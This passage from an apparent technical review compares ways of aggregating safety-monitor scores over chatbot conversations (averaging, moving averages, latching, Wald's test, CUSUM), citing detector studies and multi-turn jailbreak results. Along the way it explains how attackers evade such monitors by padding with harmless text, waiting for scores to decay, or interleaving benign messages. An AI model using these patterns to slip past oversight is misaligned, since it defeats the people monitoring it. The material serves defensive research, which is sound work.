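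This makes padding effective, but the same dilution also occurs unintentionally when someone asks for something harmful after weeks of ordinary work in the same conversation.

### The comparison on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how averaging affects a real detector. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word), and a pooling method combines these scores into one score for the whole input.

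*Mean pooling* takes the plain average over all tokens. A second method keeps a moving average, updated at each token to half the new token's score plus half the previous average, and uses its highest value. Both methods use a linear probe trained for mean pooling, so they differ mainly in the pooling step. A third probe, which the researchers selected for their further experiments, takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights, and keeps the highest result. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so its advantage may not come from pooling alone.

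The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and become openly malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations resemble them but never turn malicious, which makes them hard negatives. The long inputs attach a request to large amounts of code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, the harmful request comes before the code, after it, or just before its last block.

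The training data included some multi-turn conversations but no long inputs. For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of errors, using only a separate set of short, single-turn prompts.

| Test data and type of error | Mean pooling | Highest moving average | Selected rolling-window probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
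| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations, wrongly flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Harmless long inputs, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

On ordinary short prompts and plain short attacks, mean pooling and the highest moving average perform almost equally well. But when the researchers applied known jailbreak techniques to the short attacks, mean pooling missed 70 percent of them and the highest moving average missed only 3 percent. On longer inputs, the highest moving average has more chances to raise a false alarm, as the maximum rule does in long conversations, while mean pooling can miss attacks because more harmless text dilutes the signal. A developer who ran only short tests that included jailbreaks would have discovered mean pooling's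 misses, but not how often the highest moving average would flag harmless multi-turn conversations.

The long attacks lower the average score almost entirely through dilution. A 100-token request is about one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token input, so even a very high score for it hardly moves the average. The rolling window avoids this because text outside the window can't lower the average inside it.

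In the multi-turn results, the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to 72 percent for mean pooling, 81 percent for the highest moving average and 38 percent for the selected probe. They would add up to 100 percent for a system that flagged conversations at random. By this measure, neither of the two simpler methods, mean pooling and the highest moving average, separated malicious security conversations from harmless ones well. Their error rates differ widely mostly because they made different kinds of error.

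The miss rate alone is weak evidence about a pooling method, because changing the thresholds can move it by 30 points. Kramár and colleagues also reset the thresholds with less weight on missed attacks. Mean pooling then wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the harmless multi-turn conversations and missed 93.4 percent of the attacks, compared with 8.2 and 63.3 percent before. The same two rates became 67.2 and 13.1 percent for the highest moving average, and 1.6 and 39.4 percent for the selected type of probe.

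The selected probe still did better than mean pooling, since it made fewer errors of both kinds with the stricter threshold than mean pooling did with the looser one. No such comparison shows whether mean pooling or the highest moving average is better. The false-positive rates are also rough, because the percentages imply only 61 harmless conversations, alongside 259 attacks. Rates of 8.2 and 11.5 percent correspond to five and seven harmless conversations.

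Mean pooling may also look worse than it should because its probe was poorly trained. In tests on other tasks with another model, the researchers' linear probe had a typical ranking score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, while a standard linear classifier from earlier work scored 0.94. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

Another of their probes shows that the problem is more the weights than averaging itself. This *attention probe* takes weighted averages over the whole input, with weights that depend on the content of each token. When trained only on shorter inputs, it missed 87.9 percent of the long attacks. After training on long inputs too, it had learned to put enough weight on the few tokens that mattered, and it missed 1.3 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless inputs. Including the long inputs made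 training 22 times as expensive.

All these figures concern tokens, so they don't apply directly to averages of message scores. A token average weights each message by its length, so a one-line harmful request after several pages of pasted code barely changes the average. An average of message scores would give the request the same weight as any other message. The activations at each token also reflect the text before it, so context can raise a token's score but not the score of a message judged by itself.

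Other studies find the same weakness. When Hu and colleagues replaced the part of their detector that relates turns to one another with a plain average over turns, recall fell from 92 to 76 percent, even though the false-positive rate rose. *DataShield* (2026), which looks for risky passages in training data, compared ways of combining token scores within a passage. For all four models tested, averaging gave the worst results on both risk measures and taking the maximum gave the best. The study's explanation is also dilution, here of short risky stretches inside longer harmless passages.

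### What averaging does well

Averaging dilutes a filter's mistakes just as it dilutes a harmful request. Suppose every message in a harmless 50-message conversation should score 0.1, and each mistake raises one message's score to 0.8. One mistake is enough to flag the conversation under the maximum rule with a threshold of 0.7, while averaging with a threshold of 0.4 flags it only if there are at least 22 mistakes.

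More generally, if the errors in message scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error in the average of n scores has standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging is then most reliable for long conversations, which cause the most false alarms under the maximum rule.

This benefit shrinks when errors in the same conversation share a cause. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

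σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below σ√ρ. With σ = 0.2 and 100 messages, independent errors leave an uncertainty of 0.02, while a correlation of 0.25 leaves 0.10, and further messages hardly reduce it. Averaging therefore protects the novelist who asks one dark question but not the crime writer whose every message scores 0.5. The crime writer's scores are the same as those of PERSISTENT.

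Averaging also does well when the evidence is spread over the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize interactions that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They compared six ways of combining information across tokens. The best three were the plain average and two weighted averages, and the weighted ones were only slightly better. With little training data, the plain average was the best of the probes they compared.

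Their explanation is that the stakes of an interaction often depend on everything in it. Methods based on the maximum came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to reveal the stakes. Judging the stakes of an interaction is different from detecting whether a user has made one harmful request, and the comparison ranks inputs without testing a threshold. Even on this task, the researchers found that putting a high-stakes request next to a harmless one could lower the score their best probe gave, though that probe uses a weighted average.

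Averaging may also suit emotional harm, which can build up without any single alarming sentence. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, tracked how likely a chatbot was to use emotionally loaded words at each point in its reply. Averaging these signals gave a ranking score of 0.67, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for three alternatives. The detector is weak and its lead is small, and the researchers call the results comparable.

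### Why averages worked in a mental-health audit

The best result for averaging comes from Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each exchange by itself for concerning chatbot behavior, on a scale from 1 to 10, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the whole conversation on the same scale. The average of the exchange ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the whole-conversation rating, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order.

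Averaging suits the audit partly because the audit measures the degree to which a chatbot behaved a certain way over a whole conversation. A misuse filter is meant to detect whether anything unacceptable happened, so it should flag a conversation whose eighth exchange is unacceptable even if the first seven were harmless.

The conversations also left little room for dilution. They lasted at most ten exchanges, with a median of eight, and ended early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way, so few harmless exchanges could follow a failure and lower the average. The whole-conversation ratings changed little when the researchers later continued the shortened conversations to ten exchanges, but that is still a short conversation.

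Concern also tended to persist once it appeared. The researchers sorted the conversations into four typical patterns: low throughout, rising gradually, high from early on, and rising before falling again. None of these resembles LATE ALARM, a clean conversation with one bad exchange at the end. Similar conversations may exist within the groups, but they were not common enough to form their own pattern.

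Differences between the chatbots probably raised the correlation further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average whole-conversation rating of 1.02, almost the lowest possible, while the next best chatbot, GPT-5, had 3.02 and others were higher. Any reasonable summary of the exchanges would rank most of Claude's conversations below most of Grok 4's, which had the highest ratings. Ranking conversations with the same chatbot is harder, and the overall correlation doesn't show how well averaging ranks those.

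Even when its correlation is high, averaging can also make the errors that matter most to a safety system. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one exchange, rated 10, and behaves perfectly in seven others, each rated 1. Its average is 2.1. A chatbot that is slightly too flattering throughout, with every exchange rated 3, would have a worse average. If such cases are rare, they barely affect the correlation, but an operator who relied on the average would miss them.

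Weilnhammer and colleagues distinguish risks that are more or less categorical failures, such as helping with self-harm, from risks that depend on context and become harmful through repetition, such as too much reassurance. This distinction suggests using an average for the risks that build through repetition, especially in an audit that compares chatbots over many conversations. For categorical failures, the highest rating of any exchange is the safer guide, because good behavior elsewhere doesn't make up for the failure.

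## Giving recent messages more weight

A plain average gives LONE ALARM and LATE ALARM the same final score because it ignores the order of the messages. A system can separate them by giving recent messages more weight, so that a high score counts for less as the conversation moves on. The usual way to do this is an *exponential moving average*, a single number that the system updates after each message:

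E_t = a·s_t + (1 − a)·E_(t−1).

Here s_t is the newest message score, E_(t−1) is the previous average, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the newest message counts. Expanding the formula shows that a message k turns old has weight a(1 − a)^k. The *half-life*, the number of turns it takes for a message's weight to halve, is

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − a).

With a = 0.5 the half-life is one turn, and with a = 0.1 it is about 6.6 turns.

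A *sliding window* averages the last W messages and ignores everything earlier, so each message keeps its full weight for W turns and then loses it all at once. A window of W messages has the same average message age as a moving average with a = 2/(W + 1), so a window of three roughly matches a = 0.5. After the dark question in LONE ALARM, the average over a window of three stays at 0.33 for three turns and then drops to 0.1, while the moving average declines gradually.

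### The five examples

The table uses a = 0.5 and a starting value of E_0 = 0.

| Conversation | In truth | Value after turn 8 | Highest value | First turn at 0.4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORDINARY | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.10 | Never |
| LONE ALARM | Harmless | 0.11 | 0.44 | Turn 3 |
| LATE ALARM | Harmful | 0.45 | 0.45 | Turn 8 |
| PERSISTENT | Harmful | 0.50 | 0.50 | Turn 3 |
| FRAGMENTED | Harmful | 0.10 | 0.10 | Never |

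With a threshold of 0.4, the values after turn 8 give the right answer for four of the five conversations, more than the maximum rule or the plain average did. This method still misses FRAGMENTED.

But the result depends on when the system checks the score. At turn 3 the novelist's score is 0.44, so a live system would flag the conversation. One turn later it falls to 0.27. LATE ALARM would also fall to 0.27 if the user sent one more harmless message. The moving average separates the two conversations only because the novelist asked the dark question earlier, and a novelist who asked it at turn 8 would score the same as the attacker. Even the small difference between their peaks, 0.44 and 0.45, exists only because the average starts at zero. If it started at 0.1, both would peak at 0.45.

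The value of a also determines whether a single message can trigger a flag. If the average so far is 0.1, a message that scores s changes it to 0.1 + a(s − 0.1). With a = 0.5, a lone message must score at least 0.7 to bring the average to the threshold of 0.4, so it is flagged at the same score as under the maximum rule with a threshold of 0.7. With a = 0.2, even a message that scores 1 raises the average only to 0.28, which is too low to trigger a flag. An operator who chooses a small a for a longer memory therefore needs a lower threshold or a separate rule for single severe messages.

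A moving average can't exceed the highest score it includes, so the average for PERSISTENT never rises above 0.5, however long the conversation continues. The spacing of high-scoring messages also affects the average. Two messages in a row that score 0.6 push it past 0.4, but if the user sends one such message every three turns, with messages scoring 0.1 in between, it never rises above 0.39.

### Whether a flag should outlast the score

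*Latching* means keeping a conversation flagged once it has been flagged, whatever the user says later. A system that latches effectively uses the highest value so far instead of the current one. With latching, LONE ALARM stays flagged from turn 3 onward, so the moving average loses its advantage over the maximum rule in that example. Kramár and colleagues tested a latched score of this kind on Gemini, using the highest moving average so far, and it wrongly flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

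Letting a flag lapse allows for people changing the subject or clarifying what they meant. A toxicologist may ask an alarming question, explain the laboratory work behind it, and spend the next hour formatting a table. It also keeps a filter's mistake from affecting every later message, as it would if the flag latched. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of harmless messages, its errors are independent, and each conversation has 50 messages. About 22 percent of harmless users will get at least one refusal, with or without latching. The average harmless user loses 0.25 replies without latching and about 5.9 with it, because latching makes the first refusal end the conversation.

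One argument against letting evidence lapse is that harmless messages don't undo earlier harm. If the assistant gave dangerous instructions at turn 8, the user still has them ten harmless turns later. A user who has collected most of the pieces of a harmful answer also still has them after the score decays, and may need only one more. An attacker can also wait for the score to decay, which takes only a few harmless messages when the half-life is one turn.

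In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) built latching into a defense against multi-turn jailbreaks. Their system combines a risk rating for the newest message with judgments about the earlier conversation and the assistant's previous reply. Once the combined score is high enough for a refusal, the system refuses every later message without evaluating it. Ma and colleagues argue that later messages are probably part of the same attack, and that checking them would only give the attacker more chances to get through.

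In the paper's test on Llama-3-8B, an automated attack of up to seven turns succeeded 1.59 percent of the time against the full system and 5.15 percent of the time without latching, so some attacks recovered after a refusal. Removing any one of the system's three risk assessments had a much larger effect, raising the attack's success rate to between 17 and 26 percent.

The experiment doesn't show how latching affects harmless users, because Ma and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on single questions, where there are no later messages to refuse. The questions were harmless but chosen to look dangerous, and the system refused 18.8 percent of them, compared with 16.0 percent for Llama alone. In a long conversation, each such mistake would also block everything after it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that latching may be too conservative for general-purpose chatbots.

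### When hostile discussions calm down

Research on online moderation tests more directly whether alarms should lapse. Forecasting models process a discussion comment by comment and estimate whether it will end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 of these models on 19,578 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. Half of the discussions end with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility, and the models are not given that comment. The standard evaluation assumes latching, because one forecast above the threshold counts as an alarm for the whole discussion.

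Tran and colleagues also examined whether the models revise their alarms. A *recovery* occurs when a model raises an alarm but its last forecast is below the threshold. The recovery is correct if the discussion stays civil and incorrect if it ends in an attack. Their measure is

Recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / number of discussions.

This measure equals the accuracy of the last forecast minus the accuracy with latching, because each correct recovery fixes an error that latching would have kept, and each incorrect one creates an error that latching would have avoided. It was positive for all 13 models, ranging from 0.4 to 4.9 percentage points. Results were mixed on a smaller set of Wikipedia discussions, where two models had negative values.

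For Gemma2 9B, the most accurate model, letting alarms lapse would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 71.0 to 72.8 percent, but it would produce far fewer false alarms and miss more of the discussions that turned hostile. With latching, the model raised an alarm in 76.1 percent of the discussions that turned hostile and 34.2 percent of those that stayed civil. The two groups are equally large, so the recovery figures imply that the model had withdrawn about half of its false alarms and about a sixth of its correct ones by the end. Without latching, its recall would be about 63 percent and its false-positive rate about 17 percent.

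The benefit disappeared when the model could see only the newest comment. Gemma2 then withdrew its alarm correctly in 10.0 percent of discussions and incorrectly in 14.7 percent, and a second model showed the same pattern. One calm comment is weak evidence that a quarrel is over, so when a chat filter scores each message by itself, a low score for the newest message may be weak evidence that the earlier danger has passed. A moving average of such scores still reflects earlier high scores, but it can't show whether the new message resolves the earlier concern.

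The comparison with chatbots has limits. In these discussions, a warning comes before the attack, so there is less reason to keep the warning once tension eases. In a case of misuse, the assistant may already have given the harmful help. People arguing on Reddit are also not trying to fool the forecasting model. And in a live system, there is no way to know which forecast will be the last.

A system can also delay an alarm instead of withdrawing it later. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) first asked nine volunteers to do the forecasting task on 84 discussions. In the second of two rounds, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6 percent of civil discussions, compared with 36.2 percent for the best model, but they also caught fewer of the hostile ones. The model's estimate of the risk averaged 0.61 when the volunteers raised alarms and 0.72 when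 the model did, so the volunteers weren't just waiting for stronger signs of trouble.

The volunteers seem to have held off on raising an alarm when they expected tension to ease. The model's risk estimate fell with the next comment after 61 percent of its own alarms, compared with 24 percent of the volunteers' alarms. Some of the drops after the model's alarms would occur with any noisy score, because a score is more likely to cross a threshold when random error pushes it up.

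Kim and colleagues then built a system that tries to predict whether a conversation will recover. When the risk estimate crosses the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next comments, and the system waits if at least eight of them would bring the estimate back down. The false-positive rate fell from 34.3 to 26.7 percent and recall fell from 76.1 to 68.4 percent, while accuracy stayed at 70.9 percent. Raising the threshold alone produced most of this change, with recall of 66.8 percent at the same false-positive rate, so the simulated comments added only 1.6 points of recall.

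### Clearing a flag for a reason

A moving average lowers suspicion with every low-scoring message, whether or not anyone has looked into the earlier concern. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also smooths its risk score with a moving average, but it can reset the score after a second check. The system monitors a model's activations while the model writes a reply, and pauses the reply if the average stays above the threshold for three steps in a row. A language model then reads the request and the partial reply. If it judges them unsafe, the system ends the reply. Otherwise, the system resets the score to its starting value so that the same evidence doesn't set off another alarm.

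Without the judge, monitoring added 18.4 percentage points to the false-positive rate on harmless prompts, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. Liu and colleagues did not test the reset separately, though, and it discards real evidence if the judge wrongly clears an attack.

The three-in-a-row condition applies to tokens, but a system could use it for messages too. With a = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, it would flag PERSISTENT at turn 5 and would not flag the novelist, even with latching. It would also miss LATE ALARM, which has only one turn above the threshold.

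Online platforms make a similar choice over months. A YouTube strike for breaking the content rules expires after 90 days. YouTube normally removes a channel after three strikes within 90 days, but it can do so immediately for a single severe violation. It thus uses a sliding window for ordinary violations and latching for the worst ones. A chatbot operator could likewise let suspicion from middling scores decay but latch the flag once the assistant has given dangerous help. The comparison is imperfect because a strike records a violation the platform has already ruled on, while a message score is only a suspicion.

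An operator can also have the system restore normal service once the score has fallen but keep the flag in the log for a human reviewer. The novelist could then go on writing, and a reviewer could still find LATE ALARM after the attacker had changed the subject.

### Smoothing within a reply

Several detectors use moving averages to smooth scores within a single exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe scores every token, and during training the system averages the latest 16 scores. Without this step, one spuriously high score could cause the system to flag the whole exchange. In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average, which stores one number instead of 16.

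They tested the effect on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the safeguards. They set the threshold for each version of the probe to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so a stricter threshold can't explain the gain. Training with smoothing lowered the attacks' success rate, which fell further, to about 1.4 percent, when they also made the training focus on the most suspicious tokens. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter and much longer windows did worse.

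Sixteen tokens is roughly a dozen words, so the experiment is evidence for removing noise within an exchange but provides little evidence about discounting earlier turns. The system also combines a decaying score with a flag that persists, since one flag blocks the rest of the reply.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the noise to technical vocabulary. Harmless expert discussions of biology contain the same terms as harmful requests, and a few such terms can dominate the score. During training, the paper's probe averages its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so a single spike has less influence. In use, it adds a moving average with a = 0.1. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method improved recall by about 36 percent over earlier probes that also score text as it arrives.

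He and colleagues also penalized the probe for uneven evidence during training, but only on harmless examples. Detection got worse when they applied the same penalty to harmful examples, where the request may be in one place and the details in another. A short memory has a similar weakness, because related pieces of evidence can be far apart.

### How much memory helps

*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, compares probes with and without added memory. The simplest probe scores each token from its current activations, which already reflect the text before it. A second adds moving averages of past activations at several decay rates and learns how much weight to give each, so it can use both recent and older context. The third uses a small recurrent network, which learns what to keep from earlier tokens.

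The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test and protected model | No added memory | Moving averages | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Replies, Qwen3-8B | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| User requests, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Cyber and weapons requests, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.833 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
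| Cyber and weapons requests, Qwen3-8B | 0.708 | 0.747 | 0.704 |

Memory helped most with replies. On Qwen3.5-9B, it also reduced wrongful flags on harmless replies from 6.4 percent to between 4.2 and 4.4 percent. It made little difference for ordinary requests. For cyberattacks and weapons, the version without memory did best on two of the four protected models tested, and the moving averages did best on the other two.

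Memory also made the flags steadier. In one test, about 93 percent of the samples that the moving-average version flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5, compared with 60 to 69 percent for the version without memory. If flags can lapse, a steadier score keeps them from switching on and off every few words. But moving averages change slowly, so a mistaken flag may also last longer.

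Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested giving a detector memory of earlier user messages in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* The detector calculates how the protected model's parameters would shift if the model were trained to answer a prompt with "Sure", and compares this shift with the one typical of unsafe prompts. After each user message, they joined the latest W user messages into one text and scored it. They used the highest of these scores as the conversation score. When W is 1, this is the maximum rule, which takes the highest score of any single message.

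Sheta and colleagues used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and, as harmless examples, 2,000 WildChat conversations, although a few of these contained jailbreak templates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking score was 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for windows of three and 0.74 for the whole history. Even in conversations with at least seven user messages, single messages scored 0.86 and the whole history 0.74. They attribute the decline to dilution by harmless text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole history scored highest, at 0.59 compared with 0.56 for single messages, but no setting was much better than chance.

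A different attack made the detector fail on Llama as well. For 149 successful attacks by a program that escalates gradually, the ranking score was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with windows of three, so with the longer window the detector tended to rank attacks below harmless conversations. The users' messages in these attacks stayed neutral in tone, and the harmful content usually appeared in the assistant's replies, which the detector doesn't read, so changing the window can't recover that evidence.

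The threshold also worked much worse on real conversations than on synthetic ones. With a window of three, a threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7 percent of harmless synthetic conversations flagged 90.9 percent of harmless real ones from WildChat. An operator who tuned the window and threshold only on synthetic conversations could therefore block most harmless conversations in actual use.

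## Adding up evidence until it passes a limit

An average, whether plain or moving, can't exceed the highest score in it, so twenty mildly suspicious messages count for no more than one. A sum can keep growing with each message. In the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians worked out how to add up weak evidence as it arrives, how high the total should go before someone acts on it, and how often that limit will cause false alarms.

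### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a message is the probability of such a message in a harmful conversation divided by its probability in a harmless one. If one kind of question makes up 40 percent of the messages in harmful conversations and 10 percent of those in harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 4.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine these ratios. The *odds* of harm are the probability that the conversation is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. If the messages are independent of each other within each kind of conversation, then

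odds after n messages = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where rₜ is the likelihood ratio of message t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ.

A message with a ratio above 1 raises the total and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and that every message has a ratio of 4.

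| Messages so far | Combined ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 29% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 62% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

One such message is almost worthless as evidence, but seven take the probability past 50 percent.

Ordinary messages also affect the sum. In this example they make up 60 percent of the messages in attacks and 90 percent of those in harmless conversations, so each has a ratio of 2/3, and it takes four of them to outweigh one suspicious message. A user who sends four ordinary messages for every suspicious one will therefore look less and less harmful, so this kind of sum is also vulnerable to padding.

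A message score is not a likelihood ratio, and converting one to the other requires knowing what data the detector learned from. If a score p is an accurate probability for data in which a share b of the messages is harmful, the ratio is

r = [p / (1 − p)] / [b / (1 − b)].

A score of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, if the detector was trained on data that is half harmful. The same score gives a ratio of 9,999 if the detector's scores are accurate at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The eight scores of 0.5 in PERSISTENT could therefore be no evidence of harm or very strong evidence of it, depending on the detector.

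### When messages repeat the same evidence

Multiplying the ratios treats every message as new evidence, even when earlier messages make it predictable. For example, a novelist writing about a poisoning will ask many dark questions, and after the first few, each additional one adds little evidence.

An extreme case shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 40 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless conversations stay on a dark subject throughout, and that the rest never touch one. A dark message is four times as common in attacks, so after seven of them the calculation above gives a 62 percent probability of harm. But once the first message was dark, the other six were certain to be dark in either kind of conversation, so the true ratio is still 4 and the true probability of harm is 0.04 percent. Out of a million conversations of at least seven messages, a system that flagged those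 with a calculated probability above 50 percent would catch 40 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 99,990 harmless conversations.

Real conversations are less uniform than this, but the direction of the error is the same whenever harmless users stay on one subject. The correct ratio for each message takes the earlier ones into account:

rₜ = P(message t | earlier messages, harmful) / P(message t | earlier messages, harmless).

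For the novelist, this ratio soon gets close to 1, and the total stops rising.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate such a combined ratio for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A separate model scores each step, and the aim is to predict from the scores whether the run will fail. Because the scores within a run generally depend on each other, the researchers don't multiply separate ratios. They train a simple classifier for each step t, which estimates the probability g of failure from the first t scores together. If a share b of the training runs failed, the combined ratio is

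Mₜ = [g / (1 − g)] × [(1 − b) / b].

In their experiments, a few hundred labeled runs were enough for this to work. A classifier trained this way on chats could learn that a long series of middling scores is common among crime writers and deserves little extra suspicion. It still couldn't distinguish a crime writer from PERSISTENT if their scores were identical, but it would no longer rate both as almost certain attacks.

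### Wald's two limits

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for quality control in factories. It adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum reaches an upper limit A or a lower limit B. Applied to a conversation, the test flags it at A and clears it at B.

The limits follow from the error rates the operator will accept. Let α be the false-positive rate and β the share of harmful conversations that the test clears by mistake. Every sequence of messages that reaches the upper limit is at least e^A times as probable in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. Adding up the probabilities of all those sequences gives 1 − β ≥ e^A × α. The same argument for the lower limit gives β ≤ e^B × (1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities, which yields

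A = ln[(1 − β) / α] and B = ln[β / (1 − α)].

This is slightly inexact, because the sum usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

For α = 1 percent and β = 10 percent, the limits are about 4.50 and −2.29. A message with a ratio of 4 adds 1.39, so four in a row lead to a flag. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the probability that the flagged conversation is harmful is still only 2.5 percent. Wald's limits control how often the test flags safe conversations and clears harmful ones, so an operator who wants most flags to be correct needs a higher upper limit when harm is rare.

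Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average. But the result applies to a choice between two fully specified alternatives. Chatbot operators don't know the exact probabilities, or whether a conversation will stay the same kind throughout.

The lower limit is a particular problem because it can end the test too early. In LATE ALARM, each ordinary message adds ln(2/3), or −0.41, to the sum, so the test clears the conversation at turn 6, two turns before the harmful request. An operator can remove the lower limit and let the test continue, but then ordinary messages keep lowering the sum. After 100 of them, the sum is about −40.5, and the test would not flag the conversation until the user's 33rd suspicious message.

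### CUSUM

A method called *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum," removes this credit by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for detecting when a process changes. With message scores, the formula is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0,

where sₜ is the newest score and k is an allowance subtracted at every turn. Without the allowance, ORDINARY would reach a total of 1.0 after ten everyday questions. The table uses k = 0.3 and flags at a limit of 1.0.

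| Conversation | In truth | CUSUM after turns 1 to 8 | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDINARY | Harmless | 0 throughout | Never |
| LONE ALARM | Harmless | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | Never |
| LATE ALARM | Harmful | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | Never |
| PERSISTENT | Harmful | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | Turn 5 |
| FRAGMENTED | Harmful | 0 throughout | Never |

CUSUM flags PERSISTENT only after the user has persisted, and it doesn't flag the novelist even if flags latch. But its total for LATE ALARM peaks at 0.5, the same as for LONE ALARM, so lowering the limit enough to flag LATE ALARM would also flag the novelist. With these settings, one message can add at most 0.7, so CUSUM needs a separate rule for single severe messages, as a slow moving average does.

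If a conversation's scores rise by 0.1 per turn from 0.1 to 0.8, the CUSUM total reaches 1.0 at turn 7. The maximum rule with a threshold of 0.7 flags the conversation at the same turn, so CUSUM gives no earlier warning. CUSUM has an advantage when suspicion persists below the maximum rule's threshold.

The allowance should lie between the typical harmless score and the typical harmful one. If both kinds of scores follow normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood ratio of a score s is

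[(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²] × [s − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2].

Apart from a constant factor, this equals s − k, where k is halfway between the means. For means of 0.1 and 0.5, k is 0.3, the value in the table.

Early innocent turns don't protect an attacker, because CUSUM can start its sum after them. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, for log-likelihood ratios, that the total is the largest sum over all possible starting points, or zero when every such sum is negative. In effect, the method treats each turn as a possible start of an attack and uses the one that fits best. Five messages scoring 0.5 therefore still cause a flag after 100 everyday questions.

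Harmless messages sent during the attack help the attacker by lowering the total. A message scoring 0.1 subtracts 0.2, which is what a message scoring 0.5 adds, so the total for a user who alternates between the two never rises above 0.2. Small differences around k also matter a great deal in long conversations. A harmless user whose messages all score 0.35 gains 0.05 per turn and is flagged at turn 20, while an attacker whose messages all score 0.29 is never flagged.

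*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) applies CUSUM to chatbot conversations. The system reads Qwen2.5-7B's activations after each user message and estimates the risk that the model will comply with a harmful request. It converts this score to log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and adds the result to the running total. When the total is close to the limit, the system also simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with a harmless user. It raises an early alarm if the two simulations differ enough.

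The researchers tested this on about 30,700 multi-turn attacks. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, so neither topic nor length could reveal which conversation was the attack.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | Average warning before the model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
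| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |

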